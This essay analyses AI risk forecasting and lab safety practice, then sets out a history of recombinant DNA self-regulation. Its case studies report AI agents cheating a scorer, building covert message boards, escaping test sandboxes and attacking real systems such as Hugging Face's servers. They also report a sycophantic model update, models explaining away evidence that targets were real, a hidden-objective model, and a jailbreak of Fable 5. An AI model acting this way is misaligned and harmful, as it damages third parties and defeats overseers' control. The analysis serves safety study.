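Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were mostly close. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people for 90% confidence ranges on questions about AI progress. On one question, about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could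 be right.

Company leaders predicted the speed of AI progress better than most people expected, which makes their warnings about recursive self-improvement harder to dismiss as hype. But someone can be right about how fast a technology will advance and still be wrong about the harm it will do. A person in 1960 who foresaw the rapid growth of air travel might also have expected a huge rise in deaths, yet flying became far safer. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and that they were correct, even though people underestimated what AI could do over the same 18 months.

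The disagreement about harm was clearest in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months (Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 2023). Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, and then debated in mixed groups. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

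Months of argument, with prizes for good forecasts and persuasive reasons, barely narrowed the gap between AI experts and superforecasters on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. At the end, the median expert put it at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

In 2025 the institute scored the questions whose deadlines had passed. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. People who did well on the short-term questions did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, so the scores couldn't show who was right about the long-term risk.

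Superforecasters think smaller disasters are likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they gave a 70% probability to a major harmful event driven by AI by 2050, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. Superforecasters and experts both thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. They also thought a global AI catastrophe was about five times as likely if AI advances rapidly as if it advances slowly. If that is right, anyone who underestimated AI's speed should now raise their estimate of the danger too, though how far depends on where they started.

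### How feelings change estimates

People often judge how risky something is by how they feel about it. In a 2000 paper, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and two colleagues tested this habit, which they called the affect heuristic. Students who liked a technology tended to rate it as both useful and safe, and those who disliked it tended to rate it as neither, even though people put up with many risky technologies because they are very useful. The pattern was stronger when the students had to answer quickly.

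In a second experiment, the psychologists gave students short texts on nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text described either the risk or the benefit as high or low. Students who learned that a technology had large benefits often lowered their estimate of its risk, although they had read nothing new about it. Engineers could make the same mistake, judging models safer because they love building them or more dangerous because they have come to dislike the company.

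Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they have opposite effects on how people estimate risk. In 2001, Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported that fearful people were pessimistic about risks, while angry people were about as optimistic as happy ones. To check that the emotion was the cause, they asked students to write about something that made them afraid or angry and then to estimate the chances of good and bad events in their own lives. Lerner and Keltner explain the difference by arguing that frightened people feel uncertain and powerless, whereas angry people feel sure of themselves and in control.

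Lerner and three other colleagues ran a similar experiment with 973 Americans about two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those prompted to feel angry saw less risk of further terrorism than those prompted to feel afraid. On average, respondents put their chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at about 20%, when the true figure was close to zero.

The signers of the July statement had a vivid reason to be afraid, because the Hugging Face break-in had just become public. They may still be right, but the timing is a good reason to ask them again later. Staff who spoke to Axios in November were still worried, so the shock of the break-in probably doesn't explain all of the unease.

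Experience can also make people too bold. In a 2008 paper, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied near misses, in which only luck prevents a disaster. They asked participants, including NASA staff, to assess the manager of an unmanned space mission. When a serious problem happened to do no damage, participants rated the manager almost as highly as one whose mission had gone smoothly.

They then put people in charge of a simulated Mars rover and asked them whether to drive on through a likely dust storm that could wreck its wheels. Everyone knew the odds of damage. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed, and these people were much more likely to drive on, although the odds hadn't changed.

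In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that a near miss can make people more careful if it reminds them how badly things could have gone. The Hugging Face break-in did that for Amodei. When a model gets out of a test environment and does little, people may become less careful, especially if it keeps happening.

### Who ends up worried

A lab's safety team would contain many worried people even if AI were harmless, because people who fear AI apply for safety jobs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives some idea of how strong this self-selection can be. People who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts extinction question. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers AI Impacts had surveyed. Slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress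 may explain part of the gap.

An alignment researcher's worry is weak evidence of danger, because it may have come before the job. Worry is stronger evidence when it develops in someone who joined a lab for other reasons, or in a pretraining engineer such as Coxon. Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff at Anthropic are the most concerned has the same problem. They may know more than junior staff, but many of them founded or joined the company because they were already afraid.

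Pay, by contrast, biases researchers toward too little unease. In the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave students the file from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000. They assigned each student to one side and offered money for correctly guessing what a judge had awarded. Students on the motorcyclist's side guessed about $14,500 more on average than students on the other side, although both had read the same evidence. If a role assigned for an afternoon can bias judgment this much, several years of salary and shares can probably bias it more.

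The UCL survey has some evidence of such an effect. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, though they may also know the systems better. But Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about 3% of researchers in both academia and industry named existential risk, so working for a company doesn't seem to have changed how many people put extinction first.

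Repeated exposure also reduces fear. Therapists treat a phobia of spiders by having the patient spend time near spiders until the fear fades, which is useful because the spiders are harmless. A researcher who works with a model every day goes through something similar, but learns only that this model has done no harm so far. The danger may come from the next model, or from a rare situation that hasn't occurred yet.

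Nobody has measured whether selection has a larger effect than pay and habit across a whole lab. The answer probably varies by team, with safety researchers more likely to raise false alarms and product engineers more likely to miss real dangers.

### GPT-2, an alarm that looks overdone

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in February 2019, which Yann LeCun still mocks, is the best-known false alarm in the field. GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it, often fluently for a paragraph or more. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abuse.

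The company published a version with 124 million parameters and kept back the full version with 1.5 billion. It called this an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. It released two larger versions in May and August while it looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers. Those at Cornell University found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next size down. Those at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

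By August, two graduate students at Brown University had built and published their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November, and no wave of fake news followed.

OpenAI was right about what people would try to do with the technology, but wrong about how soon and how much it would matter. In 2024, it reported that covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its later, much stronger models to write posts and articles, though none had reached a large audience.

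Jack Clark, who worked on that release at OpenAI, reached a similar view. In a 2024 essay that Willison quotes, he wrote that sound forecasts of AI risks will come true eventually, but that "we have a poor record of figuring out" when, at what scale and how severely. He thought this was a big problem for anyone using imagined risks to justify policy today, because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He still wanted governments to monitor AI's effects and capabilities. That may be why he asked for more disclosure rather than a slowdown when he called himself deeply afraid a year later.

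The GPT-2 episode is a reason to doubt researchers' predictions of when harms will come and how severe they will be, including Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months for a dangerous botnet. But one false alarm isn't enough to estimate how often researchers are wrong.

### How much one tester's worry should count

When a tester tells a lab that a new model worries them, three numbers determine how much more likely the model is to have a serious flaw: how common such flaws are, how often the tester worries about flawed models (the hit rate), and how often they worry about sound ones (the false-alarm rate). The numbers below are invented to show the method.

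Say that 5% of new models have a serious flaw, and that the tester worries about 80% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are flawed and the tester worries about 40 of them. The other 950 are sound, but the tester worries about 190 of those too. That makes 230 worrying models, of which 40 are flawed, or about 17%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

chance of a flaw, given worry = (0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.17

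The worry more than triples the estimated probability of a flaw, but the model is still probably fine. The result would be very different with other testers.

| Tester (invented numbers) | Worries about flawed models | Worries about sound models | Chance of a flaw if worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Nearly always worried | 95% | 80% | 6% |
| Rarely worried | 40% | 2% | 51% |

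The tester who is nearly always worried catches almost every flaw, but their worry barely changes the estimated chance that a model has one. A lab would learn more from their rare calm, which would lower that chance to about 1%. The tester who rarely worries misses most flaws, but when they do worry, the model is more likely than not to have a flaw.

A second opinion helps if the testers judge separately. If two fairly reliable testers both worry without having talked to each other, the chance of a flaw rises to about 46%. If the second worries only because the first does, it stays near 17%. For the same reason, a thousand signatures on a letter are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments.

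A 17% chance would make another week of testing well worth doing, but it would not be enough to justify scrapping a model. Testers gave OpenAI that kind of signal in 2025 when they said a new version of GPT-4o felt slightly off.

Labs could replace the invented numbers with real ones by asking testers to write down their worries before the results come in, then comparing the two. They could also plant flaws in models and see whether testers find them. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth had much less access to the model and its training data. Four teams are too few to give a dependable hit rate. To measure false alarms, the researchers would also have to give the teams some sound models without telling them which were which.

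Labs can check how well testers' unease tracks danger from deception, hacking or unsafe advice, because they can find out whether the testers were right. Nobody can collect a record of hits and false alarms for extinction, so fear of it is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a measure of the danger.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers took roughly that position when Jacob Tsimerman, a fellow Fields medallist, asked him to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he had always worried more about climate change, but knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI. He accepted because he did not know how worried he should be and, with so much at stake, wanted as many people as possible to work on the question.

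## Cases where developers may have moved too quickly

OpenAI's staff had some warning before two of the company's best-known failures, but the work went ahead both times. The failures were a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users in April 2025 and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The labs have published enough about these and a few other episodes to compare what people knew beforehand with what happened, and to consider whether going slower would have helped.

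### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI gave a fuller account a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers had combined several changes that each looked good separately. One was a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

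Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged, although colleagues had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

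A few testers had a bad feeling about the update, but its metrics were good, and the company had to decide whether to hold it back. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers. The user trial was also a poor check for flattery, because it measured whether people liked the model. People often like flattery, so a more flattering model could have scored even better.

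By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

A longer trial of the same kind would probably have produced the same good numbers. A few extra days would have helped only if someone had used them to ask the testers what felt off and design a test for it. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early and announce small updates as well as large ones. Its decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after researchers raised concerns, suggests it now gives such warnings more weight.

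The testers were right this time. But OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it doesn't say in its account how often testers raised false alarms about them.

### Months of testing cut to days

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of the original GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week, to meet a May launch date its leaders had already chosen. Employees told the paper that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

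None of the catastrophes those tests were meant to guard against followed. But in August 2025 Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and cited the shortened testing in their complaint. Their 16-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Even if they are right that the company rushed, a second week of tests for bioweapons and hacking would have revealed little about how the model responds to a distressed teenager over several months.

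A Financial Times report from April 2025 offers better evidence that time matters. Some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said it took two months of testing to discover some of its dangerous capabilities. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly by automating more tests.

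Automation does save time, and a test's length is only a rough guide to its quality. Later in 2025, METR examined GPT-5 before its release and called the work "a big step forward". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits automated review of the model's reasoning, which caught many cases of cheating, and a list of questions that OpenAI answered about the model. An evaluator who can read a model's reasoning may learn more in two weeks than one without that access could in two months.

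Public accounts of testing in 2026 mostly describe periods of weeks. Anthropic says that its own staff, the American and British governments and several private groups spent thousands of hours trying to get past Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch. That total combines the hours of many people working at once, so it doesn't show that anyone had long to think. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* describes up to 30 days of early access for the US government before a wider release.

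In September, Anthropic launched its next model without pre-release tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute can still examine the model after launch, but that is too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before customers use the model. A year earlier, Anthropic had said that findings from government testers led it to improve its defences.

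### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026 began with a test of hacking skill. To see what its models could do, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many got stuck, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Some found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and searched other companies' computers for answers.

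The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face directly. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most had already obtained the expected answers by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they had found the answers.

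OpenAI had several chances to notice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) between them give this sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff on call traced it to agents using the board and decided that the evaluation could continue.
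- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared software service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed some of the gaps and later rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. Evaluations then resumed.
- By 8 July, agents had built a new board. They broke into Hugging Face over the following days.
- On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later, four days after Hugging Face had announced that somebody had broken in.

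Labs had also had a public warning in April, when Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. Researchers had told the model to try to escape, but it then published details of what it had done, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). After that, no lab could safely assume that a test environment would contain a model this capable.

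It isn't clear how uneasy anyone at OpenAI was. The team that saw the message board in May may have been alarmed or merely curious. The leaders who handled the outage in July had the power to stop the evaluation, but they did not know about the board or understand why it mattered, so nobody heard a full warning and overruled it.

OpenAI's blog post says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report published the same day, as Axios quotes it, says only that they "could have". The stronger wording seems fairer, because an outage caused by the agents under test was a good reason to find out what they had been doing before restarting them.

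More time at that point would probably have helped if staff had used it to read what the agents had written. OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's reasoning, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. When the company later ran the current version on the records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The safeguards on its public products would also have helped. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test fell by more than a factor of 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

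The model behind most of the attack was a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell, so a race to release a product doesn't explain the decision to restart, at least not directly. Training may have had more to do with it. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and some had earned rewards by doing so. Staff measured this trend only after the break-in, when it was already part of the model's behavior.

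OpenAI has since required staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty now leads to a pause, whereas in June it allowed the evaluation to continue.

The outside investigation of the agents' behavior, by METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, covers little of this history. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked across the whole test, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warnings in May and June fall outside those dates, so the public knows about them mainly from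 OpenAI.

### Anthropic finds its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Staff started on 23 July, stopped all hacking evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes these incidents as different from OpenAI's case. They were also less severe. The models used basic methods and did not have to break out of their test environments. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environments.

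Claude Opus 4.7 realised it was inside a real company's systems and kept going. Mythos 5 considered the same possibility, persuaded itself that everything was simulated, and put malicious software online, where 15 real computers ran it within about an hour. A newer research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by that progression, but three incidents in different tests are too few to establish a trend.

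Nobody seems to have been uneasy about these tests, because nobody knew the connection was open. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything either. Once staff looked, they found six bad runs among 141,006 in two days. Checking the internet connection before each test would have prevented the incidents and hardly slowed anyone down.

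Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said they also reflected two faults in the models: a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

The August post contains the most direct admission by any lab that it was moving too fast for its checks. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, "faster than our systems could vet them". In April it froze changes to them for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and returned the flawed ones to use only after fixing them. Some flawed environments still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

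Anthropic suspects that the freeze prevented worse incidents and that the remaining flaws contributed to those that occurred. To test the idea, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad in the same simulations. The experiment is good evidence that careless training can produce dangerous behaviour. But because the researchers used only flawed environments, it can't show how much harm was prevented by a month of repairs to a mostly sound collection of environments.

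Axios reports that Meta also disclosed a case in which its models hacked real systems during testing. METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies even before the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Held back in April, withdrawn in June

Anthropic was much more careful about releasing Mythos. When it announced the model in April 2026, it said that Mythos was too good at finding security flaws for a general release, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It let a small group of organisations use Mythos for defence through Project Glasswing.

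Anthropic used the next two months to build safeguards. In the final month it doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which runs on the same model as Mythos 5 but passes risky requests to a weaker one. The company set the filters to block many harmless requests as well, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dianne Penn calling the approach "deliberately more conservative".

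Three days later, Fable was offline. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive raised it with the Treasury secretary. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those on Anthropic's staff. The order came from the Commerce Department, a US official confirmed to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. This was the first time the US government had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

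Officials accused Anthropic of carelessness, and one told Axios that the company released the model knowing it could be jailbroken (*"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline*, 2026). That is true, but Anthropic had openly acknowledged the risk at launch, and it believes that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. If so, a rule against releasing any model that might be jailbroken would block every release.

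The more serious charge concerned Anthropic's response to the warning. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and another source said it had dismissed the government's concerns. People close to Anthropic deny this. They say officials phoned at 1 p.m. to demand the removal of both models within 90 minutes, gave no details of the threat, and had not objected when told of the launch in advance.

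The two sides also disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Officials told Fox Business that it unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same security flaws, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the single attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who also thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government lifted the order on 30 June, after the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

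Haste in testing was probably not the main problem. Amazon took about two days to find a weakness that weeks of tests had missed, so a longer trial with more outside testers might have caught it. The fix took less than three weeks, and Anthropic could have made it before the launch. But the weakness was minor, and the new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests.

The dispute had other causes. The White House had already threatened export controls after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cites a Washington Post report that the conflict was building before Fable came out, partly because Anthropic had just given 150 more organisations access to Mythos.

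There is a stronger case that the government moved too quickly. Sources told Axios that it had used a blunt instrument in a hurry. When access ended, customers' automated work stopped partway through, and Axios reports that some companies switched to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. Worried officials can act too quickly, just as eager developers can. Anthropic has since promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models and to provide staff to help test them, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

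Holding Mythos back gave Anthropic time to build better safeguards for the public, but it did not prevent accidents during testing. Mythos 5 put its malicious software online during one test, and in August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of the institute's own tests. The safeguards against hacking were switched off in both tests so the testers could see what the model could do.

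### Fixing problems after release

Developers can reasonably defend releasing models before finding every fault. OpenAI argues that real use exposes problems that its tests miss, and the GPT-4o episode supports this. Users made the model's sycophancy obvious in a weekend, and OpenAI restored the old version within days. Anthropic was even quicker to reverse a policy that secretly limited how well Fable 5 could help with AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company did so a day after launch, when researchers complained.

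This defence works when people can see the fault, the harm is small and the company can undo it. Those conditions held only partly for GPT-4o. OpenAI could restore the old model, but it couldn't take back advice people had already followed, and it admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal matters. The defence also barely applies to the break-ins, which happened before release. The organisations that Claude attacked had not agreed to help Anthropic find its mistakes, and most didn't know they were doing so.

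OpenAI chose to fix problems before proceeding with Astra. On 7 August it said it would slow the model's release because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first such commitment by a frontier lab. The company had concluded that Astra might pose a "Critical" risk, the level at which its safety framework required it to pause development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused any part of its development over safety before. Astra had played no part in the break-in, but the embarrassment of July must have made a pause easier to justify.

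OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after announcing the delay. By then the company had better isolated its test environments and extended its monitoring. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, approved of the pause. She argued that pacing means giving a lab "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A delay fixed in advance can be too short for a lab to meet the standard, or longer than it needs.

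Nobody can tell whether the four weeks prevented an accident, so a list of cases like these will always show more failures than successes.

### Learning from failures that became public

In most of these episodes, the warning signs were weak, and no alarmed researcher asked a manager to stop. The GPT-4o testers had a vague impression that something was wrong, OpenAI's on-call staff judged an alert to be tolerable, and Anthropic's reviewers mistook real flaws for false alarms. Good metrics, or an ordinary wish to keep work moving, outweighed these signals. The single week of testing in 2024 comes closest to a case of managers putting a launch date ahead of the concerns of worried staff.

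The tests also tended to look for problems other than the ones that occurred. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for misuse by malicious people and missed harm to ordinary users. Both labs used their hacking tests to measure what a model could do, and paid too little attention to what it might do to the outside world during the tests. Extra weeks of the same tests would have added little in either case. Staff needed time to investigate anything odd, and permission to stop the work while they did.

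But these are cases that somebody noticed, investigated and wrote about. Labs presumably also release some models quickly without harm, and nobody holds a public inquiry into those launches. Other failures may never become public, as Anthropic's might not have if OpenAI hadn't disclosed its own. Anyone who studies only known accidents will find warnings before many of them, and may conclude that the warnings were clearer than they seemed at the time.

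The companies also wrote most of the record. They chose which documents to release, and OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation. One reader of the *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* wanted AI companies to give investigators access and independence similar to what the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. That would help with major accidents, but to learn how often unease or a dismissed alert means trouble, investigators would also need records of ordinary weeks in which staff had the same doubts and were right to carry on.

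## What happened when other scientists slowed their own work

In 1974 molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments because they feared what might escape from the laboratory. They resumed seven months later, under rules they had helped write. Rogers (2023), a journalist who covered the episode, compared the biologists' request with the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI labs to pause their largest experiments. Physicists, flu researchers and synthetic biologists have also tried to slow or redirect dangerous work, with mixed success.

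### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. He planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One possible next step was to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and put off that step, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). But other researchers were soon planning the experiment he had put off, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

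By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made splicing DNA much easier. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and Berg chaired the committee that gave it. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other cells. The committee admitted it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

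Many scientists disliked the request for a moratorium, but Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed it. They led the effort, so they have a reason to remember it favorably, but no historian seems to have found an open laboratory that broke the moratorium. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments he was already running and sent colleagues a 16-page memo urging tighter limits.

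Complying was fairly easy. The committee had named only a few experiments and had promised a conference within months to decide what to do next. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, whose own work had caused much of the alarm, so nobody could accuse the committee of restraining only its rivals. Scientists also win credit by publishing, so a secret experiment would have been nearly worthless to whoever did it.

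About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who spoke there, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that participants were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be". James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, now wanted it to end without strict categories of risk.

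The scientists had also stopped the experiments that could show whether the danger was real. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, championed biological containment as a solution, which meant working with bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers described how courts and regulators might step in, and the scientists became more determined to agree on their own rules. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson and Cohen.

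The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines matched each kind of experiment to a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice at P1 to airlocks and showers at P4. Riskier work also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the lab. The NIH paid for most of this research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

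Scientists found the rules harder to follow once they were competing for an important result. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. The researchers said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved DNA, but the public learned what had happened only months later.

The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. Most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated by 1995, and high school students were doing some of them. The biologists who had seen no danger were right. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that by 1995 scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

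That doesn't make the moratorium a mistake, since nobody had the evidence in 1974. A delay of seven months and a few years of expensive precautions gave scientists time to collect it. In 1977, during the political fight that followed, Berg told an interviewer that speaking up had been right at the time, but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to choose again, according to the magazine Distillations.

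### Who was missing at Asilomar

Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants received copies but never formally discussed the letter. Senator Edward Kennedy complained afterwards that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

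The historian Benjamin Hurlbut and two colleagues develop this criticism in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They argue that the scientists defined risk as a laboratory accident because that was the risk they knew best. Participants left out biological weapons, ethics and the deliberate release of modified organisms, which later caused a bitter worldwide dispute over genetically modified crops. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), Hurlbut adds that self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has ended in "reactive distrust".

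Berg and Singer reply that they limited the agenda deliberately, partly for lack of time and partly because the other uses were still speculative. Berg also thinks the conference earned public trust because the people who raised the alarm had the most to lose from it, and reporters watched them argue. A wider meeting would have been fairer, but it would hardly have agreed on anything in four days. Kennedy's complaint would apply more strongly to AI researchers if they settled the pace of their field among themselves, because their products already reach far more people than a laboratory bacterium could.

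### The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb met in Berkeley, where Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this could not happen. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, reportedly said that all work should stop if there was even a slight chance of that happening.

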